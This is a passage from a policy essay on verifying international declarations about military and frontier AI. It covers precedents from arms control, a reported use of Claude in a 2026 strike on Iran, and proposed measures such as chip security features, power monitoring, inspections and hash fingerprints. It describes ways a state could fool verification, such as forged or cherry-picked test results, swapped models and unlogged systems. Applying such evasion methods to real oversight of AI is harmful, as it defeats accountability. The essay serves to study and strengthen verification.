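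Captured records would probably be more detailed than those in earlier cases, because computers log much of what they do and contractors may keep copies. They would also be easier to move. The half a million pages that Iraq kept in a chicken house would now fit on a memory stick. This would help a defector take records out as much as it would help a government hide them, but the government could also erase the files without leaving physical evidence such as burnt ground.

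Use of a weapon exposed Russia's Novichoks and helped to confirm the range of its 9M729 missile, but it is less likely to expose AI. On 28 February 2026 a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 120 children. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that it was probably an American Tomahawk. Investigators may be able to identify a missile from its parts, but they cannot tell from those parts which software, if any, helped to choose the target.

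The software became known through a press report. Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran* recounts a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the US command for the Middle East had used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, for work that included identifying targets. Hours before the attack on Iran, President Trump had called for a ban on the company throughout the federal government. A list of military AI systems compiled from official policy that day could easily have left out Claude while officers were still using it.

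### The chief executive who did not know

Speaking to Bloomberg in June 2026 about Claude's role in the Minab strike, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "We don't know exactly how these models were used" (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used*, 2026). He still thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. Amnesty International USA quotes a firmer version, that "a human made that final call, not Claude."

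The Next Web objects, mostly fairly, that someone who does not know how the model was used cannot know whether anyone obeyed the rule. Amodei may have known the military's general procedures, which would have given him reason to expect that an officer approved the strike. But he could not have learned from them whether an officer did so in this case, or how carefully.

Suppliers have been some of the best witnesses against false declarations, as the Soviet Union was on the missiles it supplied to Iraq. Anthropic supplied the software but, according to its chief executive, had no comparable record of how the buyer used it. The Pentagon presumably has better records. It had not released its findings on the strike by June, when a Senate committee voted to limit the defence secretary's travel money until he released them.

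### What software does not leave behind

A material balance works for uranium because uranium cannot be copied, whereas anyone with access to an AI model's file can make an identical copy. Inspectors who watch a state delete a model therefore learn only that it has deleted one copy. A state that really has deleted every copy will, like Iraq in 2002, have a true claim that it cannot prove.

Computer files also have no physical property that reveals their age, unlike North Korea's plutonium or South Africa's paper records. A file carries a date, but whoever controls the computer can change it. An official could fabricate three years of test results in an afternoon, and the file might contain no evidence of when he did it.

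Test results can be misleading even if every number is real. A ministry might run a test 20 times and declare only the best result, or test a cautious version of a system and give the army a different one. Inspectors could repeat the test, but they would also have to establish that the model they tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running models inside a protected part of the chip that can confirm which model is there without revealing its contents. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a capable state.

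The rule that a human must approve every strike is the hardest to check. Two countries' command posts could run the same software, but an officer at one might study each proposed target and reject some, while an officer at the other presses "approve" whenever the button appears. Satellite images and power use would be the same, and both governments could truthfully declare that a human approves every strike. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need to interview the officers or examine records of what they did.

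### How ready the proposed methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to check both what a state has declared and what it has left out:

- Security features in the chips would record what the chips had run.
- Devices attached to the cables would sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Power meters and other sensors would show whether the chips had done more work than the state declared, while inspectors repeated random parts of the declared work on trusted computers.
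- Whistleblower programmes would give staff a safe way to report violations.
- Inspectors would interview staff.
- National intelligence agencies would look for violations on their own.

Only the methods that rely on people are close to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Chips that aren't secure enough might have to be replaced, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as useful extras, because a determined state could evade both.

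Scher and Thiergart also found that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of development. But they thought one monitoring device could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. Inspectors could start sooner by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Like Koopmanschap and Barten, they prefer tracking chips from the factory to trying to find secret data centres later.

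The MIRI draft combines many of these methods. States would report their chips, intelligence agencies would look for unreported ones, and the treaty would provide for whistleblowers and challenge inspections. MIRI has offered this combination in answer to the objection that countries would simply cheat. MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence, so it has an interest in showing that a ban could work. Its researchers admit, however, that advances in AI could weaken the scheme. Governments might also be reluctant to request challenge inspections, as they have been under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

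The draft would also restrict some AI research, which is harder to detect than a large training run because it needs far fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, ordered by an informal judgment of their costs and benefits.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though weaker predecessors missed serious violations. It counts the INF Treaty among the strong systems, which is generous given the SS-23 missiles found in Eastern Europe. An AI treaty signed soon would in any case have to begin with verification closer to that of the weaker predecessors.

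All this work is aimed mainly at large data centres. Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and they note that narrow military systems may need much less computing power. For example, a program that recognises tanks can run on a small computer inside a drone. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. It rates the prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI in mobile devices, such as weapons, as much poorer.

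### Fingerprints deposited in advance

States could partly make up for the lack of a reliable way to date AI records by depositing evidence before anyone disputes it. Hashing, a standard mathematical procedure, turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good method nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or create another file that matches it.

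Suppose a defence ministry tests a targeting system on 1 March. It adds a long random number to its report, so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess against the report's fingerprint. It then gives the fingerprint to an international body, which records the date. Two years later, somebody alleges that the ministry invented the results. The ministry gives inspectors the report and the random number, and they recalculate the fingerprint. If it matches, the report existed on 1 March and nobody has altered it since. The ministry can therefore show that it did not write the report in response to the accusation, even though it kept the report secret for two years.

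*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the idea to a whole data centre. Equipment on the cable to the outside world would fingerprint and timestamp everything that goes in or out. Inspectors could later ask the state to show that the computing work it had declared accounts for that traffic. This is stronger than letting a ministry choose which reports to deposit, because the equipment would record all the traffic on the cable. Inspectors would still have to make sure nobody carried data in or out on a disk.

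The same method could preserve records of human approval. A military system could log each proposed target, what the officer saw, how long the file was open and what the officer decided, and deposit a fingerprint every hour. The times would be revealing. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If ten officers had approved them all that day, working without a break, each target would have received:

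10 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes

Officers may have approved many of the targets earlier, and a log could show that too, but not whether an officer spent 14 minutes weighing the evidence or doing something else.

Fingerprints have other limits:

- A false report has a perfectly good fingerprint. The deposit proves when the report existed, not whether it is true.
- A ministry could deposit a favourable report and an unfavourable one, then reveal whichever suited it. Inspectors would need a rule such as one numbered deposit for each test.
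- The ministry could refuse to hand over the file or say that it had lost it. The refusal would look bad, but the fingerprint would not reveal what the file had contained.
- A system that the state never connected to the logging equipment leaves no fingerprint at all. The 2026 proposal leaves undeclared computers entirely outside its scope.

Even so, a deposit made in 1991 would have let Iraq show that its account of the destruction was not invented years later.

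### Whether unchecked declarations are worth having

Governments might agree to declare their AI long before they agree to let anyone check the declarations. Even without checks, writing a declaration forces a ministry to ask its own staff what they have. South Korea says it discovered its secret laser work this way. A declaration also commits the state to a dated claim that a leak or a captured file can later contradict. And a contractor who sees an undeclared system knows it should have been on the list.

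An unchecked declaration gives dishonest states an advantage, because they can choose what to reveal while honest states reveal what they have. Everyone else may also become less careful once an official document exists, as happened with Libya's declaration. States would be more tempted to lie about AI, since they would know that outsiders could test very little of what they wrote about their software.

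Whether evidence can expose a false declaration depends largely on how specific the declaration is. A declaration such as "We operate 412,000 AI chips at 31 sites" is useful even if nobody may visit, because sales records, satellite pictures or one employee could show it to be false. "Humans retain appropriate control over our weapons" is compatible with almost anything an investigator might find. A government could make this second claim more useful by naming the systems it covers, the rank of the officer who must approve a strike and the records that officer must keep. An officer of that rank who had never seen such a record would know that the declaration was false.
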